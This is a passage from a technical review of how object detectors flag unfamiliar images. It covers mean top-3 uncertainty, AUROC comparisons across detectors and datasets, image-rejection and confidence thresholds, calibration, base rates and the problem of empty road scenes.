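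If the detector returned no boxes, Oksuz and colleagues set the uncertainty to a very large number, typically 10¹², so that the image counted as unfamiliar. This rarely happened, because the detectors normally keep boxes with scores as low as 0.05.

### The test images and the detectors

The experiments had a general version and a driving version, each with 45,000 ID test images. In the general version, the detectors learned to find COCO's 80 classes, and the ID test images came from Objects365, which has 365 classes. Oksuz and colleagues matched the two class lists by hand, counting "SUV" and "Sports Car" in Objects365 as COCO's "car", for example. They left out images with any of 25 classes they could not place, such as "Flask", which COCO's annotators might have labelled "bottle". In the driving version, the detectors learned to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in nuImages, a set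 of street scenes, and the ID test images came from BDD100K.

Both versions used the same 110,428 OOD images, none of which contain objects from either version's known classes. Objects365 supplied 35,190 images of things such as lamps, guitars and lobsters. Another 28,768 came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and show insects, reptiles, fish and other animals. The remaining 46,470 came from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The sets of unfamiliar images in the VOS benchmark had fewer than 2,000 images each.

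The familiar images were not especially easy. Because they came from a different collection than the training images, the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 39.9% on COCO's validation images to 27.0% on the general test images, and from 55.0% to 23.2% in the driving version. A good score had to stay low despite this change. (Corrupted copies of the same images served for a separate test.)

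The test was also easier than real use because every ID image contains at least one known object. It has no photographs of empty roads, for example. A detector for driving scenes should accept such a photograph and report that it found nothing, but with no confident box, the mean top-3 uncertainty would be high. The AUROC therefore measures how well the score separates images with known objects from unfamiliar images without any, and a detector that often processes empty but familiar scenes could do much worse.

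The general version tested six detectors. Faster R-CNN and RS-RCNN first propose regions and then classify them, while ATSS does both in one step. Deformable DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. NLL-RCNN and ES-RCNN are variants of Faster R-CNN that also predict box variances. The driving version tested only Faster R-CNN and ATSS.

### Why the sum falls below chance

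With one minus confidence as the box measure, the combining rules gave these AUROCs, in per cent:

| Detector | Sum | Mean | Top 5 | Top 3 | Top 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 20.9 | 84.1 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RS-RCNN, general | 85.8 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| ATSS, general | 66.2 | 86.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Deformable DETR, general | 85.2 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
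| Faster R-CNN, driving | 27.1 | 84.1 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| ATSS, driving | 18.8 | 92.2 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 95.7 |

Oksuz and colleagues attribute the weak results of the sum and the mean to noisy detections, since the final list can hold 100 boxes for only a few objects. This explanation fits the mean, where low-confidence boxes dilute the confident ones. It does not fully explain the sum's AUROC of 20.9%, because random noise alone would pull the result towards 50%. At 20.9%, a random familiar image has a higher sum than a random unfamiliar one 79% of the time.

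The number of boxes probably explains this reversal. Every box adds a positive amount to the sum, and weak boxes add the most, so the sum is close to a count of boxes. Faster R-CNN returned an average of 34 boxes on COCO validation images, well below the cap of 100, so the count can vary from image to image. A busy street with many boxes can therefore have a higher sum than a close-up of a house number, which may have only a few boxes that score above 0.05.

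The other detectors support this explanation. RS-RCNN and Deformable DETR have exactly the same AUROC with the sum as with the mean, as expected if they returned the same number of boxes for every image, presumably 100. The sum would then be 100 times the mean and rank the images identically. For these two detectors, the sum does not fall below chance. ATSS, which averaged 86 boxes on COCO, was often near the cap, and its sum gave an intermediate AUROC of 66.2%. In the driving version, ATSS had only three classes to assign and may have reached the cap less often, which would explain the drop to 18.8%. One could test the explanation directly by using the number of boxes alone as the score and checking whether the AUROC is again near 20%.

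The number of boxes cannot explain every result below chance. When Oksuz and colleagues averaged the determinant of the box covariance over all boxes, which removes the direct effect of the count, ES-RCNN still had an AUROC of 32.9%. The determinant multiplies four variances, so one badly placed box can have a value thousands of times larger than the others and dominate the average. Familiar images with many boxes are more likely to include one.

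The rules that use only the most confident boxes perform similarly. Changing *m* between 2 and 5 moved the AUROC by at most one percentage point, so the exact choice of three boxes matters little. The minimum was 0.3 to 1.9 points worse than the mean of the top three, probably because a single confident mistake can make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

The mean of the top three has the opposite weakness, as it can overstate uncertainty when an image contains few objects. If a photograph shows a single dog and the detector returns one box at 0.95 and two weak guesses at 0.10, the mean top-3 uncertainty is 0.62, while the minimum is 0.05. The familiar test images contain about five known objects on average in the general version and twelve in the driving version, so averaging three boxes suits them. The minimum might work better for a wildlife camera that usually photographs one animal at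 a time.

### Confidence compared with the other measures

With the top three boxes, one minus confidence did better than entropy for most detectors, but usually by less than two points. For the general Faster R-CNN, the AUROC was 94.1% with one minus confidence, 92.6% with entropy and 89.7% with Dempster-Shafer. Entropy did better only for the general ATSS, at 94.3% against 94.2%.

The way entropy is computed also matters. RS-RCNN, ATSS and Deformable DETR give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. Converting them into a single distribution over all classes gave AUROCs of about 94%. Using only the yes-or-no entropy of the most likely class gave 27.5% for ATSS and 27.9% for Deformable DETR. This entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards 0 and 1, so it is 0.69 for a box at 0.50 but only 0.20 for a box at 0.05. A box that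 almost certainly shows no known object therefore gets a low uncertainty score.

Dempster-Shafer failed for two of the same detectors, with 30.0% for RS-RCNN and 36.9% for ATSS. One possible reason is that weak evidence for many classes can add up to more than strong evidence for one. In a detector with 80 classes, a box with an output of 2 for "dog" and −6 for every other class has a confidence of 0.88 and a *DS* of 0.91. A box with an output of −2 for all 80 classes has a confidence of 0.12, but its *DS* is 0.88, so it counts as more certain.

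The box variances did worse than the class outputs, with AUROCs of about 88% for NLL-RCNN and 85% to 86% for ES-RCNN, compared with 94.1% for one minus confidence on both detectors. An object can have sharp edges even if the detector has no class for it, as with a lobster on a white plate. Oksuz and colleagues also rescaled the class entropy and the box entropy and added them, but the AUROC was 93.2% for both detectors, still below that of one minus confidence alone.

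### How the mix of images sets the headline figure

The 94.1% for the general Faster R-CNN averages results of 83.7% on Objects365, 97.6% on iNaturalist and 99.8% on SVHN. The other general detectors' results are also much lower on Objects365 (84.5% to 85.7%) than on SVHN (over 99%).

Each subset's AUROC compares its images with the same 45,000 familiar images. The overall AUROC is therefore the average of the three values, weighted by the number of images in each subset:

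(35,190 × 83.7 + 28,768 × 97.6 + 46,470 × 99.8) / 110,428 = 94.1

House numbers make up 42% of the unfamiliar images, and Objects365 photographs make up 32%. Without the house numbers, the same detector with the same score would have an AUROC of 90.0%. If 80% of the unfamiliar images came from Objects365 and 10% from each of the other sets, it would be 86.7%. The paper gives Deformable DETR 94.7% in one place and 94.4% in another. The subset values, weighted by their actual shares of the unfamiliar images, imply 94.7%.

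People rarely run a detector for everyday objects on house numbers, so the 83.7% figure is more useful for a general photo collection. It means that the familiar image has the higher uncertainty in about one pair in six, compared with about one in 500 on SVHN.

The Objects365 result is also the fairest test in the general version, because the familiar images come from the same collection. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when the familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO. The iNaturalist and SVHN images differ from the familiar ones in framing and style as well as content, so confidence may fall because a close-up of an insect looks unlike a COCO photograph, rather than because the insect is an unknown class. The bird photographs in iNaturalist, which the test leaves out, could help separate the two causes. If a COCO detector were highly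 uncertain about those too, the style of the photographs would be part of the explanation.

The driving detectors did far better on the same Objects365 photographs, with 95.2% for Faster R-CNN. Their familiar images are street scenes, which look very different from a photograph of a guitar. They also detect only three classes (pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles), so fewer unfamiliar objects resemble a familiar one. A donkey is near-OOD for a detector trained to detect horses, but much less so for the driving detectors.

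A fault in the class lists probably lowers the general result somewhat. Oksuz and colleagues matched COCO's "bird" to wild birds, ducks, geese, parrots and chickens, but listed pigeons, swans and penguins as unknown. They also listed "Other Balls" as unknown, although COCO has a class for sports balls. If a detector labels a pigeon "bird" with a confidence of 0.95, it is right, but the test counts its low uncertainty as an error. The unlabelled people and dining tables in the VOS benchmark are the same kind of mistake. The size of the effect here depends on how many of the 35,190 photographs show such objects, and the fault cannot affect the house numbers or the driving version.

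### Does training on background prevent overconfidence?

Classifiers often give high confidence to unfamiliar images. Oksuz and colleagues think a detector's ordinary confidence scores work this well because of how detectors learn. During training, a detector considers many regions of each photograph, called proposals, and most of them match no labelled object. Unmatched proposals can outnumber matched ones by about 1,000 to 1, and the network learns to give them low scores for every class. In their view, this keeps the detector from becoming drastically overconfident on things it has never seen. An ordinary image classifier has no such training, because every image it learns from belongs to one of its classes.

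They also use this idea to explain why the box variances did worse. The classifier learns from both matched and unmatched proposals, whereas box coordinates have a correct answer only where there is an object. The comparison supports this explanation because both outputs come from the same network. But the variances still reached 85% to 88%, so part of the separation may not depend on training with background. This is uncertain because the classifier had already helped decide which boxes remained in the list.

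The exact ratio seems to matter little. As Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, detectors of the DETR family make a fixed number of predictions per image, and training matches each labelled object to one of them. The network learns to give all other predictions low scores for every class, even if their boxes fit an object well. Deformable DETR makes 300 predictions per image, and COCO images contain about seven objects, so there are roughly 40 unmatched predictions for every matched one. This is far below 1,000, but the AUROC of Deformable DETR was as high as that of the others.

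The Objects365 photographs are the hardest subset to separate, which also conflicts with a simple version of the explanation, in which a detector reliably rejects anything it has seen as background. COCO photographs contain many unlabelled lamps, hats and picture frames, which the network has learned to ignore, while insects and house numbers must be much rarer there. If such exposure were decisive, the Objects365 photographs should be the easiest to separate. Background training may instead teach a network to give low scores to anything that looks unlike all of its classes. This would work well for house numbers but poorly for donkeys, because they look like horses, which are a COCO class.

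This would mean that the difficulty of the negative examples matters more than their number, and there is some direct evidence for it. Wu and colleagues removed most of a detector's false boxes by training it to treat lookalikes of its known classes as background. The detector had already trained on a vast number of background regions, but presumably few of them looked so much like its known classes.

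*SAM 3* (2025) reports a similar effect for a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase. The model's training includes "hard negatives", phrases for things that are not in the image but that an earlier version of the model wrongly outlined. Adding more hard negatives improved every measure, especially the measure of how well the model judges whether the named thing is in the image.

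Background training is therefore a plausible reason why mean top-3 uncertainty works on far-OOD images, but the 2023 experiments do not establish it. A proper test would require training the same detector several times with different amounts and kinds of background and measuring the AUROC each time.

### Later tests on newer detectors

Oksuz and colleagues also sorted images into ten bands by uncertainty and found that average precision fell as uncertainty rose. For each of four transformer detectors, including Deformable DETR and the more recent DINO, Park and colleagues computed the average precision on each image and correlated it with several image-level scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in exact proportion to accuracy, and a negative correlation would mean that it falls as accuracy rises.

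On COCO, the mean confidence of an image's top 100 boxes had a correlation of about −0.6 with accuracy, so images with higher average confidence tended to have worse detections. Averaging only the boxes with confidence above 0.3 gave correlations of 0.46 to 0.54. Park and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the unmatched predictions, which make up most of the 100 boxes. If the network recognises an object clearly, one prediction gets a high score and the scores of the others around it drop to nearly zero. If it is uncertain, the other scores stay slightly raised, which increases the average.

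This is compatible with the 85.2% that the plain mean achieved for Deformable DETR in 2023, because the two tests compared different kinds of images. The 2023 test compared images with known objects to images without any, and a few confident boxes are enough to tell those apart. Park and colleagues compared images that nearly all contain known objects, to judge how well the detector found them. An image of a crowded street can have many confident boxes and many missed pedestrians. Low uncertainty can therefore indicate that an image contains something familiar without indicating that the detections are complete.

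Their own score is the mean confidence of the kept boxes minus a multiple of the mean confidence of the discarded ones. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 to 0.66 on COCO, but only 0.28 to 0.35 on foggy street scenes, which differ from the training images in both content and quality. Becker and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that mean top-3 scores from class outputs beat those from box variances on degraded photographs, but both were weak when the damage was slight.

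Open-vocabulary detectors search for any object that a user names in words. They have no fixed list of known classes, so an image is unfamiliar only relative to the name. A system can still score the image by the highest confidence of any box, which is equivalent to the minimum rule of 2023. *DASH* (2025) does this with the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 to collect images that do not contain a given object, discarding every image in which a box scores above 0.1. In a hand-checked sample of the remaining images, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. These images came from a search for cases that mislead other AI models, so the error rate on ordinary photographs may differ.

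A low score from such a detector can also mean that it failed to connect the name to the object. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed one part from each of 118 photographs, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked whether the part was visible. At a threshold of 0.3, OWLv2 did reasonably well at not reporting removed parts, but it also missed some parts in the original photographs. At lower thresholds it confused similar things, and in one photograph it labelled the spout hole of a drinking fountain as the missing drain hole, with a confidence of 0.2. Another detector, YOLOE, found only about 70% of the parts in the original photographs even at a threshold of 0.01. One minus confidence would be high for the parts it missed, even though they were present.

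An object's size may also distort the score. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) argues that these scores mix an object's scale with its meaning. If so, a photograph of small but familiar objects could look as uncertain as one with no familiar objects.

SAM 3 instead produces a separate presence score for whether the named thing is in the image, so it doesn't need to combine boxes. This score can also be wrong. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that for concepts such as camouflaged objects, one part of the network correctly located the object, but a low presence score suppressed the detections.

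## From score to decision: how image rejection differs from a confidence threshold

Mean top-3 uncertainty ranks images from familiar to unfamiliar, but a system also needs a cut-off above which it rejects an image. Oksuz and colleagues added this image threshold to ordinary detectors, along with a confidence threshold for each class, and corrected the final scores. Both kinds of threshold use the same confidence scores, and under one choice of image score they select the same images. They differ in how many boxes the system discards and in what it reports when no box is left.

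### The order of the steps

The detector first returns up to 100 boxes, including low-confidence ones. The system then computes the mean top-3 uncertainty and compares it with the image threshold. If the uncertainty is higher, the system returns a 0 with an empty list. Otherwise, it returns a 1, keeps every box whose confidence reaches the threshold for its class, and replaces their scores with calibrated ones.

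The system has to compute the image score before it filters the boxes. Suppose the three best boxes in an image score 0.62, 0.20 and 0.08, which gives an uncertainty of 0.70. If the system first removed every box below 0.5, only the box at 0.62 would remain, and the uncertainty would drop to 0.38. No image with a surviving box could then have an uncertainty above 0.5, because every remaining score would be at least 0.5.

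Each class threshold is the one with the lowest localisation-recall-precision error on validation images:

error = (*F* + *M* + Σ(1 − *q*)) / (*F* + *M* + *T*)

Here *F* is the number of false boxes, *M* the number of missed objects and *T* the number of correct boxes. The sum runs over the correct boxes, and *q* measures how well each one fits its object, from 0 (just enough overlap to count as correct) to 1 (a perfect fit). Suppose the validation images show ten dogs. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector finds six of them with a *q* of 0.8 each and draws two false boxes, so the error is (2 + 4 + 1.2)/12 = 0.60. At a threshold of 0.4, it finds a seventh dog with the same *q* but draws five false boxes, and the error rises to (5 + 3 + 1.4)/15 = 0.63. The threshold for "dog" should therefore be 0.6, while another class may need a different value.

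For the last step, Oksuz and colleagues fitted a straight line for each class to convert raw scores into calibrated ones. The target score is a box's overlap with the real object if the box is correct, and zero if it is false. A calibrated score should therefore equal the share of boxes with that score that are correct, multiplied by the average overlap of those correct boxes. For example, a score of 0.6 is right if 80% of the boxes are correct and those overlap their objects by 0.75 on average. On the general test images, this step reduced the calibration error (the average gap between score and actual quality) of Faster R-CNN from 43.3% to 17.7%, but slightly increased that of ATSS, from 15.7% to 16.8%.

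Calibration comes last, so it doesn't affect which images or boxes the system keeps. But it can lower a box's score below the threshold the box has already passed, so a program that applies its own threshold later has to set it on the calibrated scale.

### Setting the image threshold on blacked-out images

Choosing an image threshold ideally requires both familiar and unfamiliar images, but an ordinary validation set contains only familiar ones. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes for the unfamiliar images by setting every pixel inside the labelled boxes to zero, which leaves black rectangles where the objects were. The detector should no longer find a known object in these images, so the uncertainty should be high. They used the original photographs as the familiar images, leaving out those without any labelled object.

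They then chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on these two sets. Balanced accuracy is the harmonic mean 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the share of ID images that the system accepts and *R* is the share of OOD images that it rejects. (The paper's text defines it with the false positive rate instead of *R*, but the published figures match *R*.) The harmonic mean rules out extreme thresholds, such as one that accepts every image. That threshold gives an *A* of 100% and an *R* of 0%, so the harmonic mean is 0%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%.

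For comparison, they also tried a simpler rule that uses only familiar images and sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of them. On the real test images, the two methods gave these results, in per cent:

| Detector | ID accepted, 95% rule | OOD rejected, 95% rule | ID accepted, blacked-out | OOD rejected, blacked-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 98.5 | 72.0 | 94.7 | 81.6 |
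| RS-RCNN, general | 98.3 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| ATSS, general | 96.9 | 75.2 | 93.1 | 83.0 |
| Deformable DETR, general | 97.2 | 76.8 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 97.7 | 69.1 | 94.1 | 88.2 |
| ATSS, driving | 96.7 | 73.5 | 95.9 | 77.6 |

The blacked-out images led to a stricter threshold for every detector. For the general Faster R-CNN, balanced accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.7%, with the system rejecting about 10,600 more unfamiliar images and about 1,700 more familiar ones. The gain in balanced accuracy was largest for the driving Faster R-CNN, at ten percentage points, and smallest for the driving ATSS, at about two.

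The 95% rule accepted 96.7% to 98.5% of the familiar test images, more than intended. These images came from different collections than the validation images, and a threshold that rejects 5% of images from COCO evidently rejects a smaller share from Objects365. The threshold was too lenient here, but it could just as well be too strict on another collection.

Black rectangles are also an easy kind of unfamiliar content, because a detector will rarely mistake one for a known object the way it might mistake a donkey for a horse. The method therefore doesn't account for how many lookalikes a given threshold lets through. Faster R-CNN's 81.6% rejection rate partly hides this problem, because house numbers make up 42% of the unfamiliar test images. If the system rejected all of those, which is nearly true given an AUROC of 99.8%, it rejected only about 68% of the rest.

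### Three images under both rules

The following table applies both rules to three invented images, with the image threshold and the confidence threshold both at 0.5.

| Three best scores | Mean top-3 uncertainty | Image rejection | Confidence threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.91, 0.83 | 0.10 | accepts the image | keeps three boxes |
| 0.62, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.70 | rejects the image | keeps one box |
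| 0.97, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.63 | rejects the image | keeps one box |

The rules agree on the image with three confident boxes. They differ on the image whose best box scores 0.62, where the confidence threshold keeps a doubtful detection and image rejection discards it because nothing else in the image looks familiar.

The image with the score of 0.97 is harder to judge. It could be a portrait of a single dog, in which case image rejection discards a correct and nearly certain detection, or an unfamiliar photograph on which the detector has made one confident mistake. Mean top-3 uncertainty does not distinguish between the two. Oksuz and colleagues show a real example of such a mistake, in which the driving Faster R-CNN drew a "vehicle" box with a confidence of 0.84 on a photograph without any known object. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would have kept the box, while the version with image rejection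 correctly rejected the photograph.

In the full procedure, a box is kept only if its image is accepted and its own score passes the confidence threshold. For example, an image whose boxes score 0.96, 0.91 and 0.20 has an uncertainty of 0.31, so the system accepts the image and then drops the box that scored 0.20. Adding image rejection to a detector can therefore only remove boxes, not recover objects that the confidence threshold discarded. It helps by suppressing false boxes and by reporting that the system has abstained.

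### When both rules pick out the same images

The overlap between the rules is complete if the image score is the minimum uncertainty, which depends only on the most confident box. With confidence scores *p*ᵢ and an image threshold *u*, the system rejects an image if

min(1 − *p*ᵢ) > *u*, which is the same as max *p*ᵢ < 1 − *u*.

This version therefore rejects an image exactly when no box has a confidence of at least 1 − *u*, which is also when a plain confidence threshold of 1 − *u* returns an empty list. In the table above, the minimum uncertainties are 0.04, 0.38 and 0.03, so at a threshold of 0.5 this version accepts all three images and the confidence threshold keeps at least one box in each.

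The minimum rule thus uses no more information than the confidence threshold, but its 0 marks an image as rejected, which an empty list alone does not do. An engineer could get the same signal from any existing detector by treating every empty list as an abstention, but could then never use the detector's output to identify an empty scene.

Giving the two thresholds different values does not solve this. Suppose *u* is 0.5 and the confidence threshold is 0.7. The system then accepts an image whose best box scores 0.6 and returns an empty list for it, but it rejects an image whose best box scores 0.1. It accepts an image and reports no objects only when the best score falls between 0.5 and 0.7.

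### What each part adds to the overall score

Oksuz and colleagues summarise a system in one number, the detection awareness quality. It is the harmonic mean of the balanced accuracy, the detection quality on familiar images, and the detection quality on corrupted copies of those images. Detection quality is the harmonic mean of one minus the localisation-recall-precision error and one minus the calibration error.

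In the main comparison, the best general system was Deformable DETR, with 43.5%, and the best driving system was ATSS, with 44.7%. Oksuz and colleagues call for extra care before using such detectors where safety is at stake.

These low scores come mostly from missed objects, false boxes and poorly placed ones, not from rejection. Deformable DETR's score has three parts: 88.9% for balanced accuracy, 41.7% for detection quality on familiar images and 29.6% for detection quality on corrupted ones. If it had accepted every familiar image and rejected every unfamiliar one, and the other two parts had stayed the same, its overall score would have risen only to 44.3%.

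An ablation that adds the parts one by one to the general Faster R-CNN gives similar results. With a confidence threshold of 0.5 for every class, no calibration and the 95% rule for images, the detector scored 36.0%. Using separate thresholds for each class raised the score to 36.5%, adding calibration raised it to 39.1%, and setting the image threshold from blacked-out photographs raised it to 39.7%. That last step improved balanced accuracy by 4.5 points but the overall score by only 0.6.

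A more accurate detector is not necessarily better at rejecting images. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN for longer, on images of varying size and with a larger network, which raised its average precision from 24.8% to 31.8% and its overall score from 38.5% to 45.9%. Its balanced accuracy at rejecting images went from 88.0% to 87.4%. Anyone who wants better rejection therefore has to measure it separately, because average precision and the overall score can both rise when rejection has not improved.

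### One unfamiliar frame in a thousand

The general test set has more than twice as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones. About 97% of the images that Faster R-CNN rejected from this set were unfamiliar. A camera in ordinary use captures unfamiliar scenes far less often, so a smaller share of the rejected images would be unfamiliar.

If a share *r* of all frames is unfamiliar, the share of rejections that are correct is

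*rR* / (*rR* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *A*))

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the system performs as it did in the test, with an *A* of 94.7% and an *R* of 81.6%. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar, and the system rejects about 82 of them. It also rejects 5.3% of the 99,900 familiar frames, or about 5,295. Only about 1.5% of the frames it rejects are unfamiliar.

The 95% rule does better on this count. It rejects 72 of the unfamiliar frames and about 1,500 of the familiar ones, so 4.6% of its rejections are correct. Balanced accuracy is higher for the threshold from blacked-out images because this measure gives the two error rates equal weight, however rare unfamiliar frames are. Per 100,000 frames, that stricter threshold catches about ten more unfamiliar frames than the 95% rule but also rejects about 3,800 more familiar ones. It is worth using only if accepting an unfamiliar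 frame is at least 400 times as harmful as rejecting a familiar one, which may be true for a car at speed but hardly for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

Even with so many false alarms, the system reduces the share of unfamiliar frames among those it accepts from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000. But if a person has to check every rejected frame, whether they keep checking depends on how many are false alarms. For half of the rejections to be correct at the same *R*, the system could reject only about 0.08% of familiar frames, compared with the 5.3% it rejected in the test.

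Video makes the problem somewhat easier. A strange object usually stays in view for many frames, so a system could wait for several rejections in a row before it reacts. This removes brief false alarms, but not those caused by a long stretch of dimly lit road, which affects every frame.

### The empty road

The test behind all of these figures included no familiar scenes without known objects, such as an empty road, and the procedure is poorly suited to them. It leaves such images out of the familiar validation set, and its unfamiliar images are ordinary scenes with the known objects blacked out. A street with its cars blacked out differs from an empty street mainly in its black rectangles, so tuning the threshold to reject the first is likely to make the system reject the second as well.

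The way the score is calculated leads to the same result. With an image threshold of 0.5, the system accepts an image only if its three best scores average at least 0.5, which requires at least one box at 0.5 or above. On an empty road, a detector that works properly has no such box, so the system rejects the frame. The system accepts an empty road only if the detector makes a mistake, such as falsely detecting three pedestrians at 0.80 each, which gives an uncertainty of 0.20.

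*From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) presents ImageNet photographs chosen to contain no object of any COCO class, so every box a COCO detector draws on them is false. According to the paper, these false detections remain common even in better detectors, which make fewer errors of other kinds.

The base-rate result gets worse if the system rejects every familiar but empty road. If a fifth of the 100,000 frames show such roads, false alarms rise from about 5,300 to about 24,000, and only one rejection in 300 is correct.

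In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) conclude that detectors cannot recognise unfamiliar objects from their class probabilities, which at first seems to contradict the high AUROCs of 2023. They ran Faster R-CNN and DETR on photographs that contained none of the 80 COCO classes and measured the entropy of the predictions where the unknown objects were. The entropy was low because the detectors assigned these places to the background with high probability. In their example, a car stands in front of a flock of sheep, and the car's detector gives the same output as it would for an empty road.

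The two studies define uncertainty differently. Take a box to which the network gives a probability of 0.98 for background and 0.02 for "dog". Its entropy is about 0.10, close to the minimum, because nearly all the probability is on background. One minus confidence uses only the object classes, so it is 0.98, close to the maximum. Mean top-3 uncertainty is therefore high for both the sheep and the empty road. The score does not separate unknown objects from empty scenes, and Huseljic and colleagues are right that the class probabilities offer little help with that.

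A remedy would need information beyond the list of boxes. One candidate is distance in feature space, measured for the whole image. If the stored features included plenty of empty roads, a new empty road would lie near them, and the system could accept it even without a high-confidence box. A road full of sheep might lie further away. The 2023 experiments did not include such a measure. At a minimum, anyone who sets an image threshold should include ordinary empty scenes among the familiar images and report separately how many of them the system accepts.

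### Calibrated scores on unfamiliar data

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because calibrators learn from familiar images. A detector whose scores were always accurate would give every box on an unfamiliar image a score of zero, but a calibrator that turns every 0.84 into 0.60 does so for both a real car and the false "vehicle" on the photograph without known objects. If the same increasing function rescales all scores, the order of the images under the minimum rule stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

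A calibrator can also lose accuracy on new images of known objects. Oksuz and colleagues compared the straight line with isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never decreases. For the driving Faster R-CNN, isotonic regression had a calibration error of 0.0% on the nuImages validation set it was fitted on and 10.2% on BDD100K. The straight line fitted nuImages less closely, with an error of 5.0%, but did slightly better on BDD100K, at 9.8%. Both were still far better than no calibration, which left an error of 26.5%.

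Calibration can get worse or better on new data. Huseljic and colleagues trained detectors on subsets of COCO and tested them on photographs of the same classes from Open Images. With ten traffic classes, DETR's calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.099, and its average precision fell from 49% to 38%. With only giraffes and elephants, the error fell from 0.053 to 0.046, probably because the animals in the new photographs were about 50% larger and therefore easier to detect. For the traffic classes, the entropy of the predictions looked the same on both collections, so a user could not have told from it that the probabilities had become less reliable.

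*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, reports that scores can be too high for wrong boxes or too low for correct ones, and that the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. Correcting the scores is difficult without labelled images from the new surroundings, because the usual methods assume that the validation images resemble the ones in use.

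In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found that simple calibrators fitted after training beat recent methods that build calibration into training. On COCO, which is familiar data, Deformable DETR with isotonic regression had a calibration error more than seven points lower than a version trained specifically for calibration. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites another result from Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in which isotonic regression lowered the calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0% on street scenes with artificial fog. The fog still made the detections themselves worse, so a detector can have fairly accurate scores and still miss many cars.

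A calibrator can also account for how unusual an input is. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, found that both an ordinary detector and a deep ensemble were overconfident under distribution shift. Adding the density of the training data around a detection's features to the calibrators improved their class probabilities in almost all cases. The improvement from this feature-space information supports the idea that confidence scores alone are not enough.

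How well confidence alone can identify unfamiliar images depends on the network. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts from images whether a situation will be safe. The AUROC of its safety predictions fell from 94% to between 68% and 77% on dark, blurred and otherwise disturbed inputs. Confidence, entropy and dropout barely separated these inputs from normal ones, with AUROCs of at most 54%. This result does not conflict with the 94% for mean top-3 uncertainty, because the network is not a detector and the images showed no new kinds of object. But it is a reason not to assume that figure holds for other networks or other kinds of shift.

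### Confidence thresholds under changed conditions

The class thresholds have a similar weakness, because the best threshold on one dataset is rarely the best on another. Oksuz and colleagues computed the thresholds on the validation images and, for comparison, on the test images. The two sets of thresholds differed moderately in the general version and more in the driving version, especially for bicycles.

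A well-chosen threshold roughly balances false boxes against missed objects. The general Faster R-CNN came close to this balance on the test images: 48.5% of its boxes were false, and it missed 52.3% of the objects. Only 13.2% of the driving Faster R-CNN's boxes were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Its thresholds came from nuImages and were too high for BDD100K, which includes many night and bad-weather scenes. Objects in rejected images also count as missed, but the system rejected only about 6% of the familiar images, far too few to explain the gap.

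Taylor and colleagues measured the same drift with a fixed limit on missed objects. They used conformal risk control, a statistical method that picks the highest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *L* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.20

where *L* is the average share of objects missed in *n* labelled images. With 99 images, for example, *L* may be at most 19.2%. The method then guarantees that the detector will miss no more than 20% of the objects in a new image on average, provided that the new image comes from the same conditions as the labelled ones.

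Night driving breaks that condition. With a threshold set on clear-day images from BDD100K, YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in bad weather, one threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the misses just under 20%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. Meeting the limit is thus practical in some conditions but produces far too many false boxes in others, a difference that the number of missed objects alone would not show.

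Taylor and colleagues therefore propose instead to fix λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system then keeps a box when its probability *p* of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 4. This applies Chow's reasoning to a single box, since keeping it produces a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, and dropping it produces a miss, which counts as λ false alarms, with probability *p*. As with Chow's rule, the method relies on *p* being accurate in the conditions where the system is used.

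The threshold can also adapt to each image. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, applied 17 kinds of degradation to COCO photographs and looked for the best threshold for a small person detector under each. It was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. They then trained a small extra network that uses the detector's internal features for an image to predict precision and recall at every threshold. The system uses these predictions to pick the best threshold for that image.

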